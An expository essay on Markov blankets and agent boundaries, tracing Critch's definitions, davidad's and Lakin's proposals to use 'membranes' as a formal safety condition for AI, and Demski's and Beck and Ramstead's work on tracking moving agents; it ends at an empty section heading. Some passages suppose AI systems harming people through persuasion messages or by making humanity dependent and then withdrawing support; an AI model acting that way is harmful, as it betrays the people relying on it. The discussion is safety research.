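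Garrabrant also preferred to think of the boundary as belonging to both the agent and the environment. *Boundaries vs Frames* illustrates this with continuous functions on a plane, such as a temperature at every point with no sudden jumps. The temperatures inside and outside a region must agree along its edge, so one cannot choose them independently. Once the temperatures along the edge are fixed, any pattern inside is compatible with any pattern outside. The edge therefore screens off the inside from the outside in terms of what is possible, without any probabilities.

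Garrabrant's third objection was to modeling a thing as persisting through linear time. He thought that time and boundaries were both mostly about screening off, so a theory that takes time for granted assumes much of what it should explain. Critch acknowledges in his post that a simple series of moments leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, but maintains that the concept is still useful. Garrabrant had no replacement for it. He granted that his view was not very workable as advice, and that saying something interesting about boundaries with a simple notion of time was better than saying nothing.

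### Gliders in Lenia

A LessWrong contributor later raised a problem with φ, the distribution over histories, while considering how to apply the definition to Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life. Some patterns in Lenia, called gliders, hold together as they move. A sturdy glider seems to have a boundary because it would survive many kinds of disturbance, but infiltration and exfiltration can reflect this only if φ includes histories with disturbances.

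If φ contains only histories in which a single glider crosses an empty world, so little happens that many ways of dividing up the world will show low infiltration and exfiltration, including divisions unrelated to the glider. Adding histories with bullets and other patterns should remove these accidental boundaries, but someone has to decide which dangers to include and how often they occur. One could even choose starting conditions so precisely that everything dissolves into noise and no glider has a boundary for long.

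The earlier numerical case shows how large the effect can be. The interior still copies the environmental bit directly with 90% accuracy, and only the frequency of the bit changes:

| How often the environmental bit is 1 | Infiltration |
|---|---|
| half the time | 0.53 bits |
| 1% of the time | 0.02 bits |
| never | 0 |

The boundary has the same leak in every row. An experimenter could find it by setting the environment's bit to 0 and then to 1, which would raise the chance of a 1 in the interior from 10% to 90%. Critch's formula gives zero infiltration if the passive boundary happens to hold a perfect copy of the bit, even when the interior depends directly on the environment. An experimenter could still detect that direct influence by changing the environment without changing the passive boundary.

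The contributor therefore proposed starting from stable mechanisms, such as a gun that fires bullets in random directions or a limited supply of food. A causal model of these mechanisms would show which histories are realistic and which interventions to try. Critch's definition is already causal in a trivial sense, since a distribution over complete histories includes whatever nature does to the system. But the definition doesn't specify how to choose that distribution when none is obvious. Our world may have a single correct φ, though nobody could write it down.

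Friston's theory has less trouble here because it requires the system to settle into a steady state, which determines the distribution. Critch's account doesn't require a steady state, so it can cover things that grow and die, but φ then depends on the initial conditions chosen for the world.

### Which elements remain

Critch's boundary keeps two of the five elements of Friston's meaning. These are conditional independence, which is approximate and holds from one moment to the next, and the sensory/active split, with the same permitted influences. It requires no steady state. Critch does not define internal states as beliefs about the environment, although the viscera may hold beliefs, since a decision rule can include Bayesian updating. Critch rejects free energy minimisation outright and instead requires that the system's decisions keep its decision rule accurate.

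## Membranes as a safety goal for AI, 2022 to 2024

Critch's definition describes how living systems keep themselves going. Within three months David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as "davidad", proposed turning it into a rule about what an AI system may do to people. In 2023 Chris Lakin, a writer on LessWrong, reduced the rule to one sentence, defining harm as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket.

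### A small set of conditions

davidad (2022), in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, suggested that people and AI assistants build a formal model of the world that human experts can read and check. They would also write down, in the model's language, what must not happen. An AI system would then search for a plan, and people would carry it out only if a program could prove that it very probably meets those conditions.

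Davidad's plan relies on what he calls the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions), so nobody would have to write down human values in full. The hypothesis is that some set of conditions, simple enough for people to understand, would make humanity's survival very likely. Each condition has a score of zero when fully met and a negative score otherwise, and it must be feasible to keep all the scores near zero. Kolly and Segerie give his analogy in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which is that one can protect someone's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. They add that he was optimistic about finding conditions that would be safe for a few weeks, and that relying on them for decades could be risky.

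Respect for boundaries was the condition he had most hope for. Lakin (2023), in *«Boundaries» for formalizing a bare-bones morality*, quotes the place davidad had in mind for it:

all principles that human CEV would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Davidad hoped to find a property, Q, that is far weaker than a complete ethics but strong enough to rule out extinction. Kolly and Segerie report that he expected Q to cover violence and pandemics but probably not cancer, because cancer develops inside the Markov blanket.

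Lakin also quotes a 2022 statement in which davidad imagines a "night watchman", an AI that guarantees basic security and does nothing else. Its score is that of the worst-off citizen, measured by how badly someone has violated their boundaries and how far they fall short of basic resources. This means no benefit to the majority can make up for a violation of one person. But once one person has suffered a severe violation, milder violations of everyone else don't lower the score.

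### Why boundaries might be a natural abstraction

davidad called boundaries a natural abstraction because he expected very different minds to recognise them. An AI system may describe the world in concepts that are alien to us and that change as it learns, so a rule about "people" or "dignity" could lose its meaning. A rule about which variables influence which might survive the change. He also hoped that natural abstractions would make the formal conditions short enough for humans to check.

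The idea also seemed to avoid a dispute over what people want. Critch had written that he wanted to treat boundaries as "more fundamental than preferences". Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024) gives the example of a bacterium, which one can respect by leaving its membrane intact, without working out its preferences.

None of this shows that boundaries are natural abstractions in Wentworth's sense, which requires them to summarise the information that is relevant far away. Wentworth treated the matter as open. Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes a list of his unsolved problems, one of which is how far boundaries exist "by default" in complex systems and how far something like natural selection has to produce them. Kolly remained sceptical of the plan until someone produced a mathematical model of human boundaries or a convincing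 prototype.

### One boundary in place of two

Lakin (2023), in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, simplifies Critch's diagram to three parts: the human H, the environment E and a single boundary B between them. Each part influences its own next state. H and B influence each other, as do B and E, but no arrow runs directly between H and E. With a single boundary, Critch's measure of infiltration, or inward leakage, becomes

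I(H_{t+1}; E_t | H_t, B_t)

Lakin acknowledges that real people leak, since viruses get in and brain waves get out, but argues that people actively try to reduce the leakage.

Lakin left out the active and passive parts to keep the explanation short, and says that a more thorough version would include them. The omission affects what counts as harm. If someone grabs a person's hand and makes it sign a contract, Critch's version counts this as infiltration, because the hand is part of the active boundary, which the environment may not influence directly. Lakin's version does not, because the hand is part of B, which the environment may influence freely.

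The single boundary also reintroduces the collider problem, because H and E both influence the next state of B. The human and the environment can therefore be dependent even given the full history of B. Lakin's infiltration can still be zero, but B is no longer strictly a Markov blanket.

### How an AI might find the blankets

To apply the rule, an AI system would first have to locate people's Markov blankets. Lakin suggested causal discovery, which infers a causal graph from data or experiments, and pointed to *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). Lakin asked a member of the group behind that work whether it could find agents in the real world, and the person answered, roughly, "yeah possibly".

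Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse on the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not move if someone widened the pipe.

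The method gives every variable a second node for its "mechanism", the rule that sets it. For the mouse, these are its decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual location of the cheese. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Hold every node but two fixed, vary one of the two, and draw an arrow if the other responds. Repeat for every pair.
2. Find out which responses reflect a goal. The mouse stops caring about the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so position is only a means. It responds to the cheese for its own sake, but only while its choice has some effect.
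3. Label the choice as a decision and the cheese as a utility, and assign linked decisions and utilities to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this recovers the correct graph under strong assumptions. For example, agents must always choose optimally, and the experimenter must be able to set any mechanism to any rule and make the agents aware of it. Someone must also choose the variables beforehand.

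The result is a list of decisions and goals, not a Markov blanket. It may show that a person chooses what to eat, but not whether the person's liver is inside the boundary. What counts as the agent can also depend on the analyst. A thermostat does not adapt if someone turns the heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. The experiments also involve changing the effects of people's actions, which is easy in a simulation but could itself violate the boundaries of real people.

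### The word "membrane"

Lakin came to prefer the word "membrane" for what the rule protects. "Boundary" can also mean a social rule, as in "you yelled at me and that crosses my boundaries", or an inert line on a map. *"Membranes" is better terminology than "boundaries" alone* (2023) argues that a membrane lets some things through and stops others, and that the living system maintains it. Lakin also wanted a word for something that outsiders can observe, whatever the people inside may prefer. However, "membrane" suggests something physical, which fits a skin better than a mind.

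Critch had considered "membranes" but kept "boundaries" because of its link with social norms. He replied to Lakin that LessWrong readers paid too little attention to how often those norms are about when and how to cross a boundary. Lakin's term, "membranes", restores the idea of self-maintenance from Critch's definition, but the infiltration measure doesn't include self-maintenance.

### A virus, a surgeon, a mind-reader and a message

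Lakin first listed viruses as an example of leakage, but later noted that many viruses do not break through a cell's membrane. They attach to its surface, and the cell lets them in. If the surface registers the virus before the interior changes, infiltration can be zero, as it can when a cell takes in nutrients. Lakin could not see how to distinguish viruses from nutrients without referring to preferences. Critch's requirement that the system's decision-making perpetuate itself might distinguish them, since nutrients support this and a dangerous virus ends it, but that would judge an influence by its consequences rather than its route. Because a virus may enter a cell without infiltration, it is also less clear that a rule about blankets would prevent pandemics.

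A surgeon who removes a tumour cuts through the patient's skin and acts directly on the interior. This looks like clear infiltration, and the formula has no term for consent. In a 2024 dialogue with Lakin, davidad said that without a way to handle consent, an overzealous protector could stop the operation. He thought Critch's idea of protocols for crossing boundaries would solve this and would be strictly better than his own version, but he did not see how to fill in the mathematics. Lakin answered that consent removes the conflict in the surgeon's case, though not in every case. That seems right as ethics, but the condition it adds to the rule doesn't come from the blanket.

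A mind-reading device carries information outwards. This is exfiltration, which is not a violation under Lakin's definition, however much the device reveals. Lakin thought exfiltration might also be worth tracking, but did not make it part of the definition.

The most serious case for AI safety is a message that ruins the person who receives it. If an AI system persuades someone to hand over their savings or to kill themselves, every word arrives through the eyes or ears, so infiltration is zero. A commenter objected that it "doesn't help very much" to know that an attack can come only through the expected channel. The commenter proposed instead that people live in a sealed computation that takes no input, possibly for a very long time. Lakin agreed with the objection and hoped that a later proposal would answer it.

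### davidad's test of prediction error

Another commenter asked what "piercing" a membrane would mean in seven particular cases. davidad answered with a different test. Take a model of a person in which all influence goes through the boundary, and compare it with the best model that has the same variables but allows any influence to cross. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the first model's predictions worse relative to the second's. He then judged each case:

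| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? | davidad's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Speech uses the normal flow of information through the senses |
| Destroying all their food sources | Almost surely not | Other rules must protect food and water |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Leaving out a good act causes no change |
| Sealing their house in concrete | Probably | People can normally walk from place to place |
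| Giving them food that they would have bought | Probably not | They can still refuse it |
| Offering a bad trade after they have seen an ad | Definitely not | The trader exploits a tendency without having corrupted it |
| Showing them the ad | Maybe | It depends on whether the ad is like those people normally see |

The test covers more than infiltration. Pouring concrete around someone counts as a violation because it makes the normal model of a person wrong, even if it reaches their interior only through the senses. The test therefore depends on what is normal, and davidad accepts that pouring more concrete around someone who is already a prisoner would not count. By the same reasoning, a form of manipulation could stop counting as a violation once it became common enough.

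davidad called advertising a weak point of the concept, because the familiar kind is "already pretty bad". To deal with superhuman persuasion, he suggested forbidding highly capable AI systems to communicate with people at all. Less capable AI supervisors would reject any action that they could interpret as a meaningful message. This might work, but the ban would then do the protecting.

### Harm outside the membrane, and membranes nobody values

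Other commenters described ways to hurt someone without touching their boundary, such as killing their family or isolating them. One imagined an attacker who creates minds that the victim would care about and tortures them in secret. The same commenter doubted that adding a rule against every loophole humans can find would stop a cleverer AI that wanted to do harm. Another argued that any precise definition of a membrane would either leave easy ways to destroy the person or forbid so much that ordinary life would constantly violate it. A third replied, correctly, that nobody had shown this for every possible definition, but nobody had produced a definition that avoids both problems.

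In the discussion of Lakin's compilation, a commenter imagined an AI that runs the whole economy until people can no longer survive without it, then stops running it. Lakin suggested that if the AI had promised support, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. This extends the boundary to agreements and property, for which nobody had specified a Markov blanket. To address such cases, davidad added positive goals, such as clean water and breathable air. He agreed with Lakin that protecting boundaries would not be enough for safety.

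Another question was whose blankets to protect. Lakin conceded that many possible Markov blankets are "not valued, empirically". A commenter pointed out that friendships, companies and cities also have something like membranes, and proposed a weighted sum over all of them, in which individual humans would naturally get most of the weight. When someone asked why the rule shouldn't simply specify humans, the commenter asked what would then happen to dogs, or to people outside the protected group. davidad did start with such a choice, using "boundaries" to mean mainly those of humans, and to some degree those of animals, plants and perhaps institutions. This choice is reasonable, but it is an ethical one that cannot be derived from measurements of conditional independence.

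### From a description to a norm

For Friston and Critch, a boundary helps to explain how an organism persists. In the discussion of *My current research questions for membranes boundaries*, the rule for AI is to "observe boundaries and then try not to violate them", and davidad's stronger version is to defend them as well. Explaining how organisms persist gives no reason for an AI to do either. The explanation also applies to a tapeworm, which maintains its own boundary, and most animals survive by breaking into other organisms.

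Infiltration also works less well as a norm than as a description. It measures how wrong a model of separate systems is, whatever caused the leak, but a rule against harm has to identify who caused the leak and whether it made things worse. A life-saving injection and a lethal one may carry the same amount of information across the skin. And if an AI system were certain to poison everyone with the same dose, the poison would not vary, so it would add nothing to infiltration. davidad's test partly addresses this by comparing what an action causes with what would have happened otherwise.

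### What became of the proposal

davidad went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In March 2024 he marked his 2022 draft as largely outdated by the programme's thesis. Work on the mathematics of boundaries continued, including at an April 2024 workshop that Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) describes. In a later review of the plan, one of its two explainers praised davidad's success in raising money and building coalitions, but called the complete lack of prototypes the main concern.

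ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems that would use the programme's mathematical tools, and would broaden the tools instead. It cancelled the part of the programme that was meant to develop a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI, and turned to mathematical assurance and cybersecurity. davidad became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. ARIA's stated reason was the speed of progress in frontier AI, so the change does not show that it had rejected the idea of boundaries. But the programme best placed to test that idea no longer aimed to build a safeguarded AI system.

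Lakin's version keeps only one of the five elements of Friston's meaning, conditional independence, in the weak form of low infiltration from one step to the next. It drops the sensory/active split that Critch had kept. davidad builds on Critch's definition and so keeps the split. His idea of normal operating conditions is a little like Friston's range of usual states, but the predictions come from the AI's model of the person, and the person need not predict anything.

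## Can a blanket follow an agent that moves? The argument from 2023 to 2025

An AI system that protects people's Markov blankets must track them as people move. Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, argued that this is impossible for any agent that reacts to its surroundings. He credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat, a fellow alignment researcher. Demski mainly had Critch's definition in mind, but he thought active inference made the same mistake.

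### A grasshopper that may hop either way

The argument starts from a causal graph in which each node is a small region of space at one moment. A blanket and its interior are both sets of these nodes. If an agent stays still, or moves at a velocity known in advance, one can list the nodes it will occupy and draw the blanket around them. This doesn't work if the agent's path depends on what it meets.

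*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* uses a grasshopper as its example. Suppose that the grasshopper sits in a middle cell until a shadow falls on its left or its right, with equal probability. It then hops one cell away from the shadow and stays there. There are only a few sets of nodes that one might put inside the blanket:

| Nodes inside the blanket | If it hops left | If it hops right |
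|---|---|---|
| Middle cell before the hop, nothing after | misses the grasshopper after the hop | misses the grasshopper after the hop |
| Middle cell throughout | holds only air after the hop | holds only air after the hop |
| Middle cell before, left cell after | exactly the grasshopper | holds only air after the hop |
| Middle cell before, right cell after | holds only air after the hop | exactly the grasshopper |
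| Middle cell before, both side cells after | the grasshopper and some air | the grasshopper and some air |

No set is right in both columns. The last one always contains the whole grasshopper, but the grasshopper occupies a smaller share of it as time passes. If the grasshopper hops one cell left or right at each of ten steps, it could end up in any of eleven cells. The set that is certain to contain it throughout then has 66 nodes, and the grasshopper occupies eleven of them.

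Each of these sets has a Markov blanket, since Pearl's recipe gives one for any set of nodes. Eisenstat objects that none of these blankets encloses all of the grasshopper and nothing else. Waiting to see which way the grasshopper hops doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the model before anyone learns the values of its variables. Demski adds that in a model updated with complete information, nothing is uncertain, so every set of nodes would trivially count as a blanket.

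Demski noted that one way to avoid this problem is to give the model a node for the agent at each moment, wherever the agent is. A move then changes the value of a node but not which nodes form the blanket. But whoever builds such a model has already identified the agent, so they don't need a blanket to find it. A finer model with a node for each neuron has the same problem. Korbak and colleagues had made a similar objection about the full description needed before looking for a Friston blanket.

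### The same objection in artificial life

Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behaviour in simulated systems, had already met this problem. Seven years before Demski's post, Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, imagined a simulation of the whole biosphere and asked how one would pick out a single bacterium in it. They listed three difficulties:

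- **Metabolism.** If the variables describe particles, the bacterium is soon made of different ones.
- **Motility.** If the variables describe points in space, the bacterium soon occupies different ones.
- **Counterfactual variation.** An organism can walk left or right, or eat the apple or the pear, so it occupies different variables in different possible histories.

A blanket that changes its members on a fixed timetable can handle the first two but not the third, which is Eisenstat's objection. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani concluded that any method fails if it divides the nodes into agent and environment in the same way for every history.

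They judged Friston's 2013 method less harshly than Demski did. Friston computed the blanket in his primordial soup from the interactions in a particular run, so a different run could give a different blanket. His variables also belonged to particles, which keep their identity as they move. The three researchers thought that movement might still make the method fail in a model whose variables are points in space with fixed neighbours, as in the grasshopper argument.

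They proposed representing an agent as a pattern, which is a set of variables together with the values they take. A grasshopper that hops left is then a different pattern from one that hops right. To separate patterns of interest from arbitrary ones, they required the whole pattern to be more probable than the product of the probabilities of its parts, however one divides it. For example, two fair bits that always match are both 1 with probability 1/2, while independent bits would both be 1 with probability 1/4. Biehl's thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), applied a version of this criterion to two small systems. In one of them, the patterns that met it occupied different variables in different histories, as a solution to the third difficulty requires.

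Patterns have no obvious inputs or outputs, so Biehl and Polani (2017) define action and perception for them in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*. A pattern acts at a given moment if another pattern could have been in the same place, with exactly the same surroundings, and continued differently, so that what it did could not have been predicted from its surroundings. To define perception, they hold the pattern's past fixed and group the possible surroundings by their effect on its future.

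In the grasshopper example, the grasshopper perceives the shadow. Its hop is not an action, because the shadow determines the direction. The hop would be an action if a hungry grasshopper and a well-fed one hopped in different directions from the same spot under the same shadow. These definitions give a moving thing inputs and outputs without a fixed blanket, but they assume we already know which patterns count as entities.

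### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth replied in a comment that Demski's post covered only "structural" blankets, those that cut a graph in two. Under the general definition, a blanket is any random variable that screens off one part of the world from another, and it need not be a node or a set of nodes.

Consider, for instance, the light that reaches the grasshopper's eyes. Its value is the light in the left cell if the grasshopper is on the left, and the light in the right cell if it is on the right. It is a well-defined random variable, even though no set of cells corresponds to it, because it depends on the contents of every cell where the grasshopper might be. The grasshopper's skin temperature is another such variable.

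Wentworth then objected to his own reply. Identifying which variables form the blanket seems to require knowing where the agent is, so anyone who calls an agent's boundary a Markov blanket must already be conditioning on something. He still thought that agents' boundaries were basically Markov blankets, but that the simplest version of the idea was missing a piece related to "where the agent is". Demski thought this conceded too much. He argued that one can know that skin temperature, lighting and so on together form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

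Demski is right that one can define a variable without knowing its value, but the blanket's variables have to include the agent's location. Suppose the grasshopper remembers which way it hopped. Its memory then carries one bit of information about which cell of the meadow contains the grasshopper and which contains air. The light at its eyes and the temperature of its skin may carry no information about its location, in which case they don't screen off the memory from the meadow. Adding the grasshopper's location to the blanket removes this dependence between memory and meadow.

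Critch's definition already allows variables of this kind. His viscera, boundary and environment are features of the whole state of the world, and one commenter pointed out that such a feature could include a list of the cells that the skin currently occupies. The rule that defines the boundary would stay the same while the list changed. Somebody would still have to write that rule, and nobody knows how to write it for a real grasshopper in terms of physical variables alone.

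### What Demski withdrew, and what stayed open

Demski accepted the reply. He added "[no longer endorsed]" to the post's title and referred readers to Wentworth's comment in a note. He later narrowed the retraction by changing the title to make an exception only for non-causal blankets. In a new note, he wrote that he had wrongly assumed that a blanket must "relate nicely to a causal model". Lakin had summarised the objection in his own post on Markov blankets, and removed the summary after Demski changed his mind. Three other alignment researchers had told Lakin that they did not understand the criticism and strongly disagreed with it.

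The objection therefore survives for blankets that are sets of nodes in a causal graph. According to Demski, Eisenstat was "somewhat satisfied" with Wentworth's answer but thought it raised further questions. A blanket made of arbitrary variables may lack the useful properties that a blanket made of nodes inherits from the graph. Demski guessed that the main property lost was causal direction. Critch needs to distinguish the features of a boundary that carry influence in from those that carry it out, and it is hard to see how to do this for variables unconnected to any causal graph.

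In a causal graph, one finds out what a variable influences by setting it to a value and watching what follows. One can set the light at the grasshopper's eyes to "dark" by shading the cell the grasshopper is in, waiting for night to fall on the whole meadow, or carrying the grasshopper into a burrow. These have different consequences, so "the effect of darkness at the eyes" is not yet well defined.

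A commenter suggested borrowing from work on causal abstraction by writing a second, high-level causal model, along with a map that turns each physical intervention into an intervention on the high-level variables. Carrying the grasshopper into a burrow would then count as setting two variables, light and position, while shading its cell would set only light. This seems the right kind of answer, but the map again has to come from someone who knows what a grasshopper is, and nobody in the discussion worked the idea out.

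### The grasshopper as the unit

A commenter who defended active inference replied differently to Lakin's summary, saying that the argument is wrong to treat cells of space-time as the things that have properties. In this commenter's view, physicists study objects, and an object's position is one of its measurable properties, like its mass. The best predictive model of a grasshopper describes its age, hunger, temperature and distance from whatever attracts or frightens it. In such a model, a hop changes the grasshopper's properties but not its boundary.

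This is a sensible way to model a grasshopper, and biologists presumably do much the same. But it is the workaround Demski had already described, in which the model contains the agent from the start. Another participant asked how an AI system would locate these properties in the first place, which matters if the AI is supposed to find people's boundaries by itself. The same participant doubted that space was the main problem, since the relation between an agent and its environment changes over time and movement is only the most visible example.

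### Beck's comment

Jeff Beck, a neuroscientist who works on the free energy principle, commented on Demski's post that most examples in the literature use blankets with fixed members, but that the definition does not require this. Blankets can move, and they can exchange matter with what is inside and outside them.

Beck also argued that blankets alone do not define objects, because there are far too many of them. Every node has one, and he said that the overlap of several nodes' blankets is also a blanket. Another commenter doubted this and gave a counterexample, a three-by-three grid with arrows running right and down. The blankets of the top left and top right corners share only the node between them. Knowing that node's value does not separate any group of the remaining nodes from all the others, so the commenter was right. Beck's conclusion doesn't depend on the mistake. Combining the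 blankets of several nodes, and leaving out the nodes themselves, always gives a blanket for the group, so any collection of nodes has one, however scattered.

Beck defines an object by the statistics of its blanket, meaning the probability of each possible course of events at its boundary. Replacing its inside without changing these probabilities would leave it the same type of object. Engineers similarly describe a device by its inputs and outputs and ignore its workings. Anyone who knows the blanket's statistics, and which parts of the boundary are inputs and which are outputs, can calculate the probability of each action given everything the object has sensed so far. The same statistics describe how the environment responds to the object, so a type always belongs to a particular environment.

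### An algorithm with labels that change

About sixteen months later, Beck and Maxwell Ramstead turned this idea into an algorithm in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. They argue that the usual requirement of fixed membership wrongly excludes flames, whose material is always changing, and also admits too much, since any stretch of unburned fuse would count as a thing.

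The input is a recording of many small elements, such as the points along a fuse. At each moment, each element has one of three hidden labels: object, boundary or environment. The model also has three groups of large-scale variables: z for the object, b for the boundary and s for the environment. An element's measurements depend only on the group that matches its current label. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, writes out the equation for the large-scale variables. Leaving out a constant term, it is

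(s, b, z) at the next moment = A × (s, b, z) now + noise

A is a table of numbers that sets how strongly each group influences the others. The entries that would link s directly with z are fixed at zero, so the object and the environment can influence each other only through the boundary.

The labels obey a similar restriction:

| Label now | Environment next | Boundary next | Object next |
|---|---|---|---|
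| Environment | possible | possible | forbidden |
| Boundary | possible | possible | possible |
| Object | forbidden | possible | possible |

As the grasshopper lands, a cell that held air would first become boundary and then object. The recording therefore needs frames close enough together to catch the cell while it is boundary. If the grasshopper moved its own length between two frames, some cells would have to change directly from environment to object, which is impossible under the model.

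Both the labels and the large-scale variables are unknown, and calculating their exact probabilities would take too much computation. Beck and Ramstead use variational Bayes, the approximate method that Bruineberg and colleagues used to show why blankets save work. It alternates between the unknowns:

1. Given a current estimate of the large-scale variables, work out how probable each label is for each element at each moment.
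2. Given those labels, estimate the course of the large-scale variables.
3. Adjust the numbers in A, the typical measurements for each label, and the rates at which labels change.
4. Repeat until the estimates settle.

The evidence lower bound is a score that rises when the model fits the data better and falls when the model is needlessly complicated. Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each test system and reported the run with the highest score.

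The choice of blanket depends heavily on a preference for simplicity. The free energy principle gives no reason to prefer one blanket among the enormous number available, and Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that they had to add a principle of parsimony from outside it. Under that principle, the best labels are those that give the simplest description of the whole system.

The score is also the negative of variational free energy, so the algorithm minimises free energy, but it is the free energy of the researcher's model of the system. Beck and Ramstead claim that labelling something as an object minimises the labeller's surprise, which they contrast with the usual claim that things minimise surprise. In Bruineberg and colleagues' terms, this is inference with a model.

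### Four test systems

Newton's cradle is a row of five hanging balls. When a ball swings into one end, the ball at the other end flies out. An earlier method with fixed blankets found a single object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The new algorithm found two main solutions. In the more common one, the object was whichever balls were swinging, on either side, and the environment was the balls at rest. A ball was part of the boundary only for the instant it moved fast during a collision, so most of the time the boundary contained no balls. In the other solution, the resting balls were the boundary, and a swinging ball counted as the object when it was on one side and as the environment when it was on the other.

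The burning fuse is the most relevant test for Eisenstat's argument. Beck and Ramstead simulated 200 flames on a line of fuel, measuring temperature, fuel and oxidiser at 200 places and 800 moments. They varied the fuel along the line and the oxidiser over time, so the flames travelled at different speeds, sometimes irregularly, and some went out. In the best-scoring runs, the algorithm labelled the burning zone as the object, with a boundary in front of it and another behind. When one flame went out, its object label disappeared. In some lower-scoring runs, the labels were less sensible. For example, the algorithm labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object.

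The variables inside the flame tracked how much heat it released, while the environment's variables tracked where the flame was. This does not support interpreting the flame's internal variables as beliefs about its position.

In the Lorenz attractor, the chaotic system that Friston used in his soup, a single point circles one of two centres and occasionally switches to the other. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near one centre, "environment" near the other, and "boundary" in between. The "object" here is a phase of the point's motion and doesn't enclose anything. Beck and Ramstead suggest that one could see the point as a single object that changes its identity.

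The simulated cell comes from Particle Lenia, in which particles attract and repel one another until they form a nucleus and a membrane. The researchers allowed the algorithm eleven objects, and it used five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. It kept relabeling eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane as they moved, so it could follow material through changes of role. But it treated the membrane as a new object when it grew flagella-like structures, and the nucleus as a new object when it tightened. A rule to protect the cell would have to treat all of these as stages of one cell.

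### How far this answers Eisenstat

The fuse example addresses the core of the objection. The flame's speed depends on the oxidiser, so no fixed set of points and moments contains exactly the flame in all 200 recordings. The algorithm instead infers the labels separately for each recording. In effect, it treats the object's location as another unknown variable, which Wentworth thought was the missing piece. This also lets the division differ between histories, as Biehl, Ikegami and Polani required. However, nothing in the four systems chooses a direction in response to what it senses.

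The version that Beck and Ramstead tested would also model such a choice badly. In their general scheme, the way labels change can depend on the state of the boundary, so a shadow on the grasshopper's eyes could affect which cells the grasshopper occupies next. They dropped this link to keep the calculations manageable. The algorithm can still label a recording, because the measurements show where the grasshopper went. Without measurements, the labels soon spread out until they no longer show where anything is. Beck and Ramstead accept that their version "cannot be relied upon for prediction", and they plan to remove the simplification.

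The claim that these boundaries are Markov blankets also has a gap. Beck and Ramstead rely on path blankets. They reason that once we observe the boundary's history, we can treat it as a known force acting on two independent systems. That would be correct if someone had set the history from outside, but when we only observe it, the boundary can be a collider, as Lakin's single boundary was. Suppose the change in b is the sum of s, z and some noise, all independent and equally variable. Once we know the change, s and z have a correlation of −0.5, because a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. The sensory/active split, which Demski also wanted for input and output, would prevent this. The paper mentions the split, but the algorithm does not impose it. The algorithm therefore searches for a boundary that carries all direct influence, which is a weaker condition than being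 a Markov blanket.

The user must choose in advance the elements, what to measure about each, the maximum number of objects, and how many large-scale variables each object may have. Those variables must evolve linearly, so the model treats any nonlinear behaviour as noise. Because the zeros in A are there from the start, the algorithm always returns a division with the required structure. Finding a division is therefore no evidence that the system has a real boundary, though the score can show that one division describes the data better than another.

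Still, the algorithm needed much less information in advance than Demski's dilemma would suggest. It started from measurements at fixed places and recovered something that moves through them, without being told which points on the fuse were burning or being given a node labelled "flame". Demski's second option, a model that contains the agent from the start, therefore has a milder version, in which the model assumes only that there may be some objects and leaves their locations open.

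### Objects and agents

Most people wouldn't call a flame or a swinging ball an agent, but the algorithm has no test for agency. Beck has said that, on a strict reading of the free energy principle, the difference between an agent and an object is a matter of degree. A cleaner boundary wouldn't be a better sign of agency. *understanding agency through markov blankets* points out that rocks have sturdier boundaries than living things, and suggests that rocks are in a sense too independent of their environments to be agents.

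Possati ran into a related limit while adapting the algorithm for product design. The algorithm finds the boundary that best fits the data, regardless of its function, but a designer wants the boundary that makes a cup work as a cup. Possati therefore added functional requirements to the score. When the data were weak, these requirements largely determined what kind of object the algorithm identified. Anyone using the algorithm to find agents would likewise have to add a requirement that only agents meet.

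One candidate is Kenton and colleagues' test, which Google DeepMind (2022) describes as a precise experimental process for assessing whether a system contains an agent. The test checks whether a system would adapt its behaviour if the effects of that behaviour changed. A flame would not, but a grasshopper that can learn probably would. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm could supply the variables the test needs, but combining the two would still require experiments, because the algorithm works from recordings.

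A later attempt from within alignment, Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, looks for agents using only recordings. Zarncke groups variables that share a lot of information, checks whether each group has a blanket, allowing for a small leak, and reduces the number of groups if the check fails. He then sorts each group's variables into sensory, active and internal. On simulated data, the method merged agents that shared resources or interacted. It also counted separate solar panels as one agent because they all responded to the sun in the same way. Zarncke accepts that a fixed set of raw measurements can't form a blanket around a moving agent, and proposes using quantities that stay the same as the agent moves. His current program still assigns each measurement to one group for the whole recording, so it could not follow the grasshopper.

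## How far the two groups read and answered each other, 2018 to 2026

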